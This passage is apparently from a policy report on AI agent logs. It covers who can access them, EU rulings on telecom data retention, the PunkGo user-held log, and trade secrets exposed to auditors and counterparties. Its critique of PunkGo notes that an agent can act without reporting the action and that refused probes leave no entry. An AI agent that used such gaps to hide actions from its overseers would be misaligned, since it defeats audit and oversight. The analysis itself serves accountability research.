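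Both grounds depend on facts that vary by case. A company whose contract forbids the provider from reading or reusing its data has a better claim to confidentiality, and prompts that a lawyer writes or requests have a better claim to be work product. An agent makes it easier to lose the protection by accident. If the clinic's manager, before calling a lawyer, asks the booking agent to collect every email about a disputed deposit, anyone who reads the log can see what the manager was worried about and in what order.

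### Employers, providers and police

Employers have the easiest access to records of what their staff do with agents, because they usually deploy the agents and already have the logs. They can follow how a receptionist works without installing monitoring software. If the company's administrators also set the retention period, an employee who deletes a conversation cannot be sure it is gone. The GDPR limits what an employer in the EU may do with such data, but employees cannot object to monitoring they do not know about.

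Providers also review conversations themselves. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers see ChatGPT conversations in which its systems detect a plan to harm others, and that it may report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. This can protect people when the threat is real. But reviewers see a conversation before anyone knows whether it is, so they can also end up reading the conversations of people such as crime writers or nurses, whose ordinary questions may look alarming. With an agent, the reviewer could also see what the user bought, whom they wrote to and which files they opened.

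Police can also demand logs. OpenAI regularly publishes the number of government requests it receives, but a provider's counts leave out requests sent to deployers, users or the services that agents call. If the police obtained the clinic's log from the clinic, no provider would count that request. The published figures therefore can't show how often governments obtain agent logs overall.

Stored logs also attract thieves, and an order to preserve evidence increases the amount of data stored. OpenAI had to keep data from April to September 2025 that it would otherwise have deleted within weeks. A thief who broke in during 2026 could have found chats that their authors believed were gone.

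Reuse is harder to judge because some of it is useful and fairly careful. For a research paper on how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI removed identifying details from a million messages and let no one on the research team read them. A similar study of agent logs could show which tasks fail most often. But a log that a clinic keeps to settle disputes may also be used to train models or measure staff performance, and the patients and receptionists could not easily find out.

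### Personal agents that run all day

An always-on personal agent combines records that different parties used to hold. Suppose the receptionist connects one to their work email, private email, calendar and bank account to prevent clashes and pay bills. Its log would contain a patient's chemotherapy dates, the receptionist's own medical appointments and their job application to another clinic. If the agent checked for new messages every ten minutes, it would add more than 52,000 entries a year even if no messages arrived. Entries triggered by the receptionist's own activity would show when the receptionist woke up and when they were at work.

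The clinic would have a legitimate claim to only some of these entries, such as a record of the agent sending a patient's details to the wrong person. Someone would have to read or filter the whole log to separate those entries from the rest, and neither the clinic nor the receptionist is neutral. The patient is also worse off, because their data is now in a private log that the clinic's deletion schedule does not cover.

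Separate logs, the AEPD's remedy for shared models, would help here too. They can't fully solve the problem, because the agent is useful when it combines information from the accounts. A log entry explaining why the agent moved a dental appointment may have to mention the patient whose booking conflicted with it. An employer could avoid most of this problem by blocking personal agents from work accounts, but employees would then lose the benefit of combining them.

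### Warrants, short retention and zero-retention contracts

People who defend keeping logs point out that the law already restricts access to them. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to obtain the content of stored messages from a provider, and a judge grants one only if there is probable cause. This protects people from indiscriminate searches by police, but not from requests in civil lawsuits, where the other side only needs to persuade the court that the records are relevant and the request is proportionate. The newspapers obtained 20 million chats this way without accusing any user of wrongdoing. Warrant requirements also don't limit laws that make companies store data, though the EU's courts have separately limited such laws.

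Deleting logs early protects against thieves and employers as well as courts. But a court can suspend a deletion schedule such as OpenAI's ordinary 30-day period, and the people affected may have no say. Logs deleted before the order arrives are beyond its reach, so short retention helps privacy, but opposing parties distrust it for the same reason. The newspapers alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant share of its logs since December 2023, when the Times sued.

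A zero-retention contract gives stronger protection because it doesn't depend on a promise to delete data later. Under such a contract, OpenAI does not log the prompts a business customer sends or the answers it returns, so it had none of these customers' data to keep under the preservation order. However, the provider also can't help reconstruct an incident. If the clinic's agent sent a test result to a stranger, the clinic would have to find out why from its own records.

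The contract also covers only the provider. The clinic, the booking service and the oncologist's email company may all have records of the same appointment. A deployer that wants to control its own evidence is probably better off with zero retention at the provider and a modest log of its own than with full logs at both. But the deployer may be the party at fault, and this arrangement gives it control of the most complete record.

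### Logs that users hold themselves

Another proposal is to give the log to the person the agent acts for. Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that individuals are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of everything an AI agent does on their own hardware. The argument takes the existing idea that people may see the data others hold about them and extends it to actions that software takes on their behalf. The proposal is attractive for privacy because a log kept on a personal computer is not part of a provider's collection of millions of logs.

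Zhang built PunkGo, a program that keeps such a log. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks that the agent has permission and enough budget left, adds the action to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. The user can require human approval for chosen actions. The agent runs commands itself and then reports hashes of the input and output, so the log entry need not contain the full text. The hashes are useful in a dispute only if somebody keeps the originals.

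The program is fast enough for one person. Recording an action typically took less than 1.3 milliseconds, and a proof that one entry belonged to a log of 10,000 was 448 bytes. When Zhang changed a stored entry directly, bypassing the program, the proof for that entry failed, as it should. A test with 100,000 entries was impractical because the program loads every hash in the tree each time it adds an entry. An agent that took 1,000 actions a day would reach that size in just over three months, so the design needs further work before anyone could rely on it for years.

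The larger problem is that PunkGo's log can be incomplete. PunkGo records what agents report and does not check that the reports are true. As Zhang describes the design, an agent that sent an email without submitting the action would leave no entry. The log also omits attempts that PunkGo refuses. In one test, five forbidden actions out of 20 produced no entries, which Zhang counts as correct behaviour. An investigator would disagree, since repeated attempts to open a forbidden file are often the first sign of trouble. Zhang replies that each attempt uses up some of the agent's budget, which discourages probing. However, PunkGo rejects forbidden actions before it calculates how much budget they would use, so it is hard to see how these attempts would reduce the budget. Zhang notes that logging refusals could be an optional extension.

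The program also can't protect the log from the computer's owner, because anyone with full administrative access can stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the tree. This matters little if the owner only wants to know what their own agent did, but a bank would have no reason to trust the log if the owner used it to contest a payment. Zhang suggests periodically publishing the root of the tree to an outside service, or running the program inside protected hardware. PunkGo can export signed roots for publication, but Zhang had built neither safeguard.

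The legal case for user-held logs is also weaker than it looks. Zhang presents PunkGo as a way for individuals to comply with the AI Act by themselves, but the Act does not treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so most would have no logging duty. Zhang also argues that most data protection laws would not apply because people would hold data about themselves, but a log of emails and payments also contains data about others. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but this would not cover a receptionist who handles patients' appointments with a personal agent, because that is the clinic's work.

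### When the audited party keeps the record

A user who holds the log has the same conflict of interest as a clinic or provider that holds its own. Any of them can alter entries, delete them on schedule, or choose which ones to show. OpenAI may have had a good reason to publish only some passages from the Hugging Face transcripts, but readers could not check whether the unpublished passages supported the same conclusions.

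Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets courts penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit. But the rule only helps once somebody expects a lawsuit or knows enough to sue, and the clinic's patient may never learn that much.

Storing hashes with an outsider is an easy improvement, but it can't reveal an action that the custodian never logged. To detect one, an auditor needs a second record from someone with different interests, such as the booking service's entry for the deposit. The auditor may need only the time, amount and reference number to compare the two logs, so neither side has to disclose the patient's name.

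## EU court rulings on mandatory telecom data retention

No EU court has yet decided how far governments may require companies to keep records of what AI agents do. The closest precedents concern laws that made phone and internet companies store data about all their customers in case the police needed it later. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has ruled on such laws repeatedly since 2014. It calls this practice "general and indiscriminate retention" because it covers people whether or not anyone suspects them of anything. The court has mostly rejected the practice as a way to fight crime, but it has allowed more exceptions over time.

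### What the Data Retention Directive required

The EU adopted the Data Retention Directive in 2006 so that police in every member state could obtain the same kinds of data when investigating serious crime. Telecom companies had to keep traffic data, which shows who contacted whom, when and for how long, and location data, such as the mast a mobile phone was using. Each country chose a retention period of six months to two years. The directive did not cover the content of calls or messages.

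The metadata alone was revealing. *Court rules Directive to be a serious and disproportionate interference*, a summary by the London barristers' chambers 5RB, lists what it could show about each customer: whom they had contacted and how, when and where they did so, and how often they contacted particular people. A patient's regular calls to an oncologist would suggest an illness, just as the clinic's regular bookings do.

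### Why the Court annulled the directive

The Court declared the directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), after courts in Ireland and Austria asked whether it was valid. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but found that the directive interfered with the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights more than that aim strictly required.

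*Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists the faults that the judges found in the directive. It covered everybody, with no limits by time, place or person. It did not define which crimes were serious enough for police to use the data, and it did not require anyone to approve their requests beforehand. It set the same retention range of six to 24 months for every kind of data, with no objective criteria for choosing a period. It also made no exception for data under professional secrecy, such as a record of a patient's calls to a doctor, and its rules on security and deletion were too weak.

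The Court treats storing the data and giving the authorities access to it as two separate interferences with people's rights. Strict access rules therefore can't make a law that requires too much storage lawful, and the police aren't entitled to see data just because it was stored lawfully. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, stress that storage is an interference even if nobody ever opens the data. They write for EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, and its Danish ally IT-Pol. Part of the Court's reasoning in 2014 was that people who know a company is storing their data may feel constantly watched.

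### Tele2 Sverige and the national laws

The 2014 judgment struck down the EU's data retention directive, but many countries still had national retention laws. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), which concerned Swedish and British rules, the Court ruled that countries could not make telecom companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. It based the ruling on the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law on the confidentiality of electronic communications.

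The Court allowed targeted retention to fight serious crime. A law could, for example, cover particular people or areas if it also limited the kinds of data, the means of communication and the retention period. Companies had to keep the data inside the EU and destroy it when the retention period ended. Before authorities could access the data, a court or an independent body had to review their request. The authorities also had to tell the person concerned once this would no longer endanger the investigation.

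Two years later, in *Ministerio Fiscal*, the Court accepted that police may need less justification for less revealing data. Investigators wanted the names of people who had activated SIM cards in a stolen phone. The Court let police obtain basic identity data for ordinary crimes, because a name and address alone reveal little about someone's private life.

### La Quadrature du Net I and Privacy International

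On 6 October 2020 the Court ruled on French and Belgian laws in *La Quadrature du Net I*. The judges ranked the permissible purposes by importance, so that a more intrusive measure needs a more important purpose.

Under EU court rulings, a country may require telecom companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data only when it faces a genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. The order must be temporary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. To fight serious crime, a country may require companies to keep, for a limited period, the IP addresses from which all customers connect to the internet. It may require them to keep other traffic and location data only on a targeted basis. For ordinary crime, it may require them to keep everyone's basic identity data. Authorities may use stored data only for the purpose that justified keeping it or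 for a more important one.

The Court also permitted "quick freeze" orders, which require a company to preserve data it already has when investigators need it. It allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only to counter threats to national security, and required a person to check each positive result.

*Privacy International*, decided the same day, concerned British rules that required telecom companies to pass bulk traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies. The Court rejected this requirement even though its purpose was national security, which ranks highest in the Court's hierarchy. During a serious threat, a government may therefore require companies to store everyone's data, but not to hand all of it to the agencies.

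The exception for national security has proved hard to limit. Mildebrath and González Vidal report in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* that French prosecutors have continuously affirmed a threat to national security since 1994. French courts accept this, though critics say it has turned the exception into the rule.

### SpaceNet and short retention periods

Germany tried to satisfy the Court by requiring companies to store less data for less time. To fight serious crime and prevent serious dangers, its law required them to keep traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. The law excluded email and the phone lines of certain counselling services.

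In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court rejected the law as far as it required general retention of traffic and location data for fighting serious crime. The obligation still covered nearly the whole population, and the judges found that even a few weeks of such data could allow precise conclusions about someone's habits, movements and relationships. This is the most useful of the rulings for judging whether a short deletion period makes an extensive log acceptable. A short period helps, but the retention is still general rather than targeted.

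### La Quadrature du Net II and watertight separation

In April 2024 the Court became more permissive about IP addresses. *La Quadrature du Net II* concerned a French authority that pursues people who share copyrighted files online. The authority receives suspected infringers' IP addresses and asks internet companies for the names behind them. The 2020 ruling had not allowed companies to store everyone's IP addresses for investigations of ordinary crimes such as this kind of copyright infringement.

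The judges allowed it provided the law requires a "genuinely watertight separation" between IP addresses and other stored data. They reasoned that storing an address need not be a serious interference if nobody can combine it with a customer's location or contacts. Countries must regularly check that the separation works. The French authority also needs independent approval before linking a repeat offender's name to further information about them, if the combination could reveal precise details of their private life.

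Until then, the main question had been which data a company stored. After the ruling, the way it stored the data could also change the result. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that some lawyers see a complete change of direction, while others think the ruling applies only to its particular facts.

### Advocate General Szpunar's opinion

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed extending the reasoning about separation to all traffic and location data in his opinion of 3 September 2026 in case C-661/24, *Académie Fiscale and Others*. An advocate general proposes a solution to the Court before the judges decide. The opinion concerns a Belgian law from 2022 that, according to MLex (2026), makes telecom companies keep user data for 12 months. The questions before the Court concern data that companies keep to combat fraud, malicious use of their networks and security breaches.

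Szpunar would let countries require general and indiscriminate retention for any of the purposes in the ePrivacy Directive, including fighting crime. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), companies would have to store only what is strictly necessary, keep the categories of data separate throughout the retention period, and prevent anyone from combining them during that time.

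He nevertheless proposes that the Court find several of the Belgian rules incompatible with EU law because they authorise the storage of a very broad set of data without requiring real separation between categories. The rules also give companies too much discretion, since in some circumstances companies can decide which data they need and extend the retention period. Mondaq's *AG Opinion Flags New Data Retention Compliance Risks For Irish Telecoms* notes that Ireland's law also contains no express rule on separating categories, so it may face the same objection.

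One of Szpunar's arguments is that the existing rulings force companies to maintain several overlapping datasets, one for each purpose, and that each extra dataset increases the risk of a breach or misuse. Berthélémy and Lund agree that the rules have become too complicated, but blame the exceptions the Court has added since 2020. In their view, Szpunar would simplify the law by lowering the standard of protection.

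His proposal has another difficulty. Police want traffic and location data mainly because together they show who was in contact with whom, when and where. Keeping the categories separate so that nobody can combine them would remove much of the data's value as evidence. But if police can combine the categories after obtaining them, it is hard to see why storing the data should count as harmless.

Advocate General Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, who had not ruled by 20 November 2026. On that date, Berthélémy and Lund were still urging them to reject his approach.

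### The debate about a new EU law

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has been considering a replacement for the 2006 directive. It planned to complete an impact assessment in early 2026 and said a proposal could follow by the end of June. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath) reports that the assessment's results had still not appeared in July and that a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations. Berthélémy and Lund were still writing about the Commission's plans in November.

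In the meantime, national rules differ widely. Italy in effect keeps traffic data for six years for investigations into organised crime and terrorism, while Austria and Slovenia have no general retention duty. Germany's government has proposed keeping IP addresses for three months.

Police argue that without a new law, they lose evidence. Europol and Eurojust, the EU agencies for cooperation between police forces and between prosecutors, warned in 2025 that companies routinely delete traffic data before requests for it arrive. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency Outcome Paper* (2025), which summarises the views of national governments, adds that some crimes, such as sharing images of child abuse online, leave few other traces. Traffic data can also clear innocent suspects.

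Many governments consider the Court's alternatives inadequate. Police cannot know where a murder will happen, so targeting high-crime areas could leave a victim in a remote village with less protection. Telecom networks are also hard to divide along the boundaries a law might draw. A quick freeze order preserves only data that still exists, and some companies delete theirs within days.

EDRi replies that police already have access to plenty of data and that the Commission should act against countries whose laws breach the existing rulings. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, is less opposed. It welcomes common rules if they follow the case law, but warns that a duty on every company that handles data could amount to mass surveillance. In 2024 it also said that the reasoning about IP addresses in *La Quadrature du Net II* could not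 justify wider retention of traffic and location data. Szpunar now proposes extending the reasoning in that way.

The evidence that general retention works is thin. The European Commission (2025) says that 85% of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence, but that includes far more than data kept only because a law requires it. In a 2020 study for the Commission, police could not provide reliable figures on how often such data had been decisive. Mildebrath and González Vidal also describe a 2026 academic study of 11 countries, which found that crime fell after retention laws began, with a delay of at least a year. The effect seemed to come from deterrence, not more arrests. If so, these laws work partly by making people feel watched, which is one of the harms the Court identified in 2014.

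In figures that member states supplied around 2011, about 90% of the data police requested was no more than six months old when they first asked for it, and about 70% was no more than three months old. These figures probably understate the demand for older data, because police had little reason to request records that companies had already deleted. Even so, they support a retention period of several months better than one of several years. Most governments now want data kept for about one year, and for at least six months.

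### Applying the tests to agent logs

The law is unsettled on how the telecom rulings would apply to agent logs, so the table is only an analysis. It applies six tests from the rulings to the logs that the AI Act requires and to a hypothetical law that would make every provider keep full agent transcripts for the police.

| Test | Logs under the AI Act | Full transcripts for the police |
|---|---|---|
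| Purpose | Finding risks in a product and monitoring its use | Fighting crime, which has not justified general retention of traffic and location data |
| Content or metadata | Relevant events, with some content where a decision depends on it | All content, which no telecom retention law in these cases required |
| Who is covered | People whose data a high-risk system handles | Everyone who uses an agent or appears in its work |
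| Duration | At least six months, with no maximum in the Act | Unlikely to pass merely because the period is short |
| Access | The company, and authorities that make a reasoned request | Police, probably only with independent approval beforehand |
| Separation | Not required | Probably necessary, but hard to achieve without making the log useless |

The hypothetical law would be especially vulnerable because it would require full transcripts. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the judges found that the directive had left the essence of the right to privacy intact because the retained data did not reveal what people had said. A law that required transcripts would not have that defence. The Charter does not allow a law to destroy the essence of a right, so even an important purpose might not justify it.

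All these rulings concern metadata, so leaving content out of a log does not automatically make it harmless. The rulings count against the suggestion by Kaptein and colleagues that auditors could have broad access to the metadata of agent actions.

The AI Act does better than telecom retention laws in whose data it covers. Telecom retention laws require providers to store call records of millions of people who have no connection with any crime. If an employer uses a high-risk system to screen job applicants, every applicant's record is directly connected with the purpose of the log, because an investigator can only detect discrimination by comparing the people the system rejected with those it accepted. It may therefore be necessary to record every applicant, but not necessarily to include their full applications in the log.

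Duration is less clear. The AI Act's six-month minimum matches the shortest period in the 2006 directive, and it too applies to every kind of data in the log. The clinic's schedule, which deletes the body of an email early and keeps the amount longer, is closer to what the judges wanted. Companies can make similar distinctions after the first six months.

Separation suits a telecom company better than an agent's deployer. An internet company can find the customer behind an IP address by linking two pieces of data, but someone investigating an agent usually has to link many. If the clinic keeps recipients, payments and patients' file numbers in three separate stores, an employee who steals one store learns fairly little. But if a patient complains that the agent paid the wrong specialist, the clinic must combine all three, which Szpunar's condition would forbid until the retention period ended.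 A more workable rule would keep the stores apart in daily use and let an independent person approve combining them for a specific complaint. That would probably not meet Szpunar's condition, but it would resemble the Court's rules on access.

Szpunar's objection to the discretion given to Belgian companies could also apply to the AI Act, which leaves most companies similar choices. A critic could say that the Act therefore lacks the clarity and precision that EU law requires. A defender could reply that the GDPR already limits those choices, whereas the Belgian rules expressly allowed companies to keep more data.

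Quick freeze may be the most useful idea to borrow. It resembles the selective pause in deletion that Maatman and colleagues recommend for lawsuits, but a complaint or incident could trigger it. OpenAI's agreement to preserve only the logs linked to named web domains was similarly narrow, while the earlier order covering most ChatGPT users was closer to general retention. The police objection also applies, because a freeze is useless if the log has been deleted before anyone notices the problem, as could have happened in the Medicare case.

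### Where the comparison fails

The AI Act differs from the telecom laws most in its purpose. It makes companies record how a product behaves so that they can find and correct faults, whereas the telecom laws made companies collect evidence about their customers for the state. A judge may well consider the AI Act's records a smaller intrusion, even if both kinds of record name the same person.

The telecom rulings since 2016 also rest largely on the ePrivacy Directive, whose rules on traffic and location data apply to communications services. That includes an email company, but probably not a company whose model drafts the email. A challenge to the AI Act's logging duties would have to rely on the Charter directly, as the Court did when it annulled the 2006 directive.

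AI logs stay with the company, as telecom data did under the directive until the police asked for it, but the AI Act gives the police no special channel for obtaining them. Under Article 21, the authorities that supervise AI systems can obtain logs from a provider by making a reasoned request, but the logging rules were not designed to supply criminal investigations. Police can still use their ordinary powers to demand a log that already exists.

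The rulings also do not directly cover a log that a company keeps by choice, such as the clinic's, because they concern duties that governments impose.

A new retention law could remove some of these differences. The expert group that advised the Commission wanted the rules to cover present and future "data handlers", including service providers of any kind that could supply electronic evidence. Governments have suggested including cloud storage, payment services, online shopping platforms and food delivery, many of which an agent might use on someone's behalf. Neither list names AI providers, but the expert group's wording is broad enough to include them. Most governments would exclude content, so a provider might have to keep the time, tool and recipient of each action but not the prompt. The law would then require retaining everyone's data to fight crime, which the Court rejected in *Tele2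 Sverige* and *SpaceNet*.

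## Trade secrets in logs shown to auditors, regulators and counterparties

Data protection law covers the patient's information in the clinic's log, but not the clinic's 250-euro spending limit or the provider's instructions to its model, because neither is personal data. Companies mostly rely on trade secret law to keep such information from competitors. That protection depends partly on how they share the information, so a clinic that carelessly shows its log to an outsider can lose the protection permanently.

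### What makes information a trade secret

*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three conditions for information to count as a trade secret. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have easy access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The person who lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

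According to the National Law Review's *Protections Afforded by EU Trade Secrets Directive*, the EU definition of a trade secret follows TRIPS, a World Trade Organisation agreement, and resembles the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also requires reasonable measures to keep the information secret and economic value that comes from secrecy.

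A company can share a trade secret without losing legal protection for it if the recipient has a duty to keep it confidential. If the clinic emails its log to a supplier who has no such duty, a court may decide that the clinic did not take reasonable steps to keep the contents secret. Once competitors generally know the contents, no court can make them secret again. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide data that a company had given to a regulator, the US Supreme Court said that disclosing a trade secret to people with no duty of confidentiality extinguishes the owner's property right.

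### What a log gives away

The clinic's deposit of 180 euros is a weak secret by itself, since the oncologist knows it and can tell anyone. A year of deposits is a stronger one, because a rival could learn the clinic's referral patterns from it. The EU definition of a trade secret covers information that is secret "as a body", so a list can qualify even if outsiders know individual entries.

An agent that negotiates has more information to keep confidential. Suppose the clinic asks a second agent to buy an ultrasound scanner for no more than 40,000 euros. The agent first offers 31,000 euros. After each refusal, it raises its offer by half the remaining distance to the limit. It offers 35,500 euros and then 37,750, which the seller accepts.

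The seller has seen all three offers, so if it learns the rule from the log, it can work out the limit, L, from any two consecutive offers, x₁ and x₂. Since x₂ = x₁ + (L − x₁)/2, the limit is L = 2x₂ − x₁, and the first two offers give 2 × 35,500 − 31,000 = 40,000. The seller could therefore calculate the limit even if it were blacked out, as long as the rule stayed visible. It would then know that the clinic had been willing to pay another 2,250 euros, and could use this when the clinic needs a maintenance contract.

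Other parts of a log can be just as revealing:

| Part of the log | What an outsider could learn | Whose secret it may be |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions (the system prompt) | Approval limits, priorities and how the agent should treat particular customers | Deployer or provider |
| List of available tools | Which systems and suppliers the company uses | Deployer |
| Tool results | Supplier prices and private discounts | Deployer and supplier |
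| Rejected options | The second-best supplier, and why it lost | Deployer |
| Results of rule checks | Where the company's thresholds lie | Deployer |
| Reasoning | How the model breaks down and solves a task | Provider, and deployer for the business content |

Some of these secrets belong to a party that has no say in the disclosure. If a supplier gave the clinic a confidential discount, showing the tool result to an auditor could breach the clinic's contract with the supplier, even if the clinic does not mind.

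### Training a rival model on the log

The reasoning in a log may be more valuable to a provider than any price in it. Maienza, in *Trade secrets in the AI era*, notes that an AI system's competitive edge often comes more from how developers trained it than from its source code. A competitor can copy some of the results of that training by training its own model on the system's output, a technique called distillation.

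A rival may not need many logged examples to train its own model. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues trained an existing open model on 1,000 questions with answers and reasoning from one of Google's models. The open model's score on a difficult mathematics exam rose from about 27% to 50%. But the researchers had carefully chosen those questions from a pool of 59,000, and records of 1,000 bookings with the same few specialists would be much less useful to a rival. The risk is greater for agents that do varied and difficult work, such as legal research or security testing.

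Providers often prohibit customers from using a model's output to train competing models. An auditor who receives the log from a customer may never have agreed to those terms, so the audit contract should repeat the ban. Providers can also return only a summary of the model's reasoning, so that the customer's log contains less to copy. But investigators then lose the raw reasoning, which may be the best explanation of why the agent acted as it did.

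### Regulators and Article 78

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check whether products comply with EU law. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give these authorities full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need it for their tasks. The authorities can obtain source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and only after other tests and audits have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

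Logs lack this extra protection, because Article 21 requires only a reasoned request. The difference matters for agents because their deployers often write business rules in ordinary language instead of program code. If the scanner agent were high-risk and its log included its instructions, an authority could obtain the bargaining rule more easily than if the same rule were in code.

Article 78, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces in full, is the company's main protection. It requires authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets and other business information. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and they must secure it and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. An authority checking whether the agent stayed within its limit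 should therefore request the records of the relevant purchases, and would struggle to justify copying the clinic's whole log.

Article 78 still lets authorities exchange information with each other and issue warnings, and it doesn't affect companies' duties to provide information under criminal law. The Commission and EU countries may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

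The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, stronger powers over the systems it oversees directly. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the office can inspect premises, demand explanations, appoint outside auditors and order a company to keep data that the office considers necessary. A company that refuses an inspection or a binding request for information can face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover per day.

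The same amendments also let a company under investigation see the AI Office's file, which may contain a competitor's or customer's logs, but only under a "negotiated disclosure" that protects business secrets. If the parties cannot agree on terms, the office sets them. A secrecy claim doesn't stop the office from using any information it needs to prove an infringement.

### Auditors, contracts and secure rooms

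Article 78 probably binds outside auditors whom the AI Office appoints, since they help to apply the Act. It does not bind a private firm that the clinic hires to check its agent, so the clinic has to protect its secrets by contract. The contract should name the people who may read the log, state the purpose of the audit, and require the firm to delete its copies afterwards. It should also say whether the firm's staff may use AI tools, because an auditor who pastes the log into a commercial chatbot sends the clinic's secrets to another custodian.

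Pseudonyms, such as file numbers in place of patients' names, can hide people's identities from an auditor, but the auditor would still see every price and limit. Under the Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying people. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that EU governments want to write this approach into the GDPR.

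For the most sensitive material, the auditor can read the log on its owner's premises instead of receiving a copy. The AI Act uses this approach for some systems that police and immigration authorities develop themselves. The technical documentation stays on the authorities' premises, and only supervisory staff with the right security clearance may read it or a copy.

US courts have detailed procedures for showing source code to an opposing party. Under a model order from the federal court for the Northern District of California, the owner loads the code onto a computer without internet access in a secure room. The other side's lawyers and experts can search it there but cannot copy it onto another device, and they may request limited portions on paper. Auditors could inspect an agent log in the same way, taking away only their findings and a few agreed extracts.

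The weak point of an inspection room is that the owner of the records controls it. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased search results that the newspapers' lawyers had saved on a machine provided for inspecting OpenAI's training data. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not its original folder structure or file names. The newspapers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested. Whatever the cause, auditors should be able to keep a protected copy of their own work.

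Even in a secure room, auditors can't be sure that the custodian has loaded the real log, so they still need hashes held outside the company. No team could read the 50 petabytes in OpenAI's Medicare review by eye, so auditors of large logs may need to bring their own search software or language model and run it inside the room.

### Counterparties and opponents in court

Counterparties are the most dangerous readers because they can profit directly from the secret. If the scanner's seller claims that the clinic's agent also agreed to a five-year maintenance contract, the seller needs the messages about maintenance and any acceptance, but not the 40,000-euro limit. The clinic could hand over only those messages under a confidentiality agreement. But the seller might reasonably suspect that the clinic had picked the messages that helped its own case, and take the dispute to court.

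In the United States, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(c) lets a judge excuse a party from revealing a trade secret or limit how it is revealed. The protective order in the ChatGPT case restricted who could use the 20 million chats. A stricter order, for attorneys'-eyes-only review, lets outside lawyers and approved experts read the material but keeps it from their own client. Under such an order, the seller's outside lawyer could read the whole negotiation but could not tell the seller the clinic's limit.

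Letting only lawyers see the log makes the case harder to run. The seller's lawyer may find an entry that defeats the seller's claim but be unable to explain to the seller why it should settle. An entry might also contain an error that only the seller's sales staff would notice. Courts sometimes deny access to lawyers who also advise the client on pricing or other competitive decisions, because they cannot forget what they have read.

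The EU directive gives courts less room to exclude the client. Article 9 lets courts restrict access to documents and hearings, but at least one person from each party must have access, as well as the lawyers. The duty of confidentiality continues after the case ends, unless the court finds that the information was never a trade secret or the information later becomes generally known.

Article 9 covers only cases about the unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure of a trade secret, so it does not apply to the dispute over the maintenance contract. Protection in an ordinary contract case depends on national law. Germany extended similar measures to other civil cases in 2025. A cryptographic proof might answer a narrow question, such as whether the agent stayed within its limit, without disclosing the figure.

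### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

People affected by an automated decision are in a weaker position than a company with lawyers and a contract. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

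The information CK received was apparently wrong. It showed that she had very good credit, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The Austrian court handling the case asked whether she was entitled to enough detail to check the explanation, and whether a judge could examine the trade secrets on her behalf.

The judges ruled that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A company could, for example, explain how a change in the person's data would have changed the result. It does not have to hand over its algorithm, and a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation.

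If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because EU law requires a decision in each case.

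The ruling would apply to the eligibility agent if it refused patients specialist care without meaningful human involvement. A rejected patient would be entitled to an explanation, and a public health authority or its contractor could not withhold it simply by calling the agent's rules secret. The ruling would not directly cover the booking agent, which carries out a doctor's decision. The patient could still request their own data from that agent's log. The Court had held in earlier cases that a conflict with trade secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

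Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts disputes about when and how companies must consult an authority, and more work for authorities. The Court didn't specify how someone like CK may challenge evidence that only the judge has seen. An independent expert would help, especially with a log of thousands of model calls, but someone would have to pay the expert.

### Pending changes to the Data Act

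EU governments are also reconsidering how the Data Act treats trade secrets. The Act lets users of connected products, such as networked ultrasound scanners, obtain the data those products generate. It gives no general right to the logs of a software-only agent, but it may cover some of an agent's records if a manufacturer builds the agent into a scanner.

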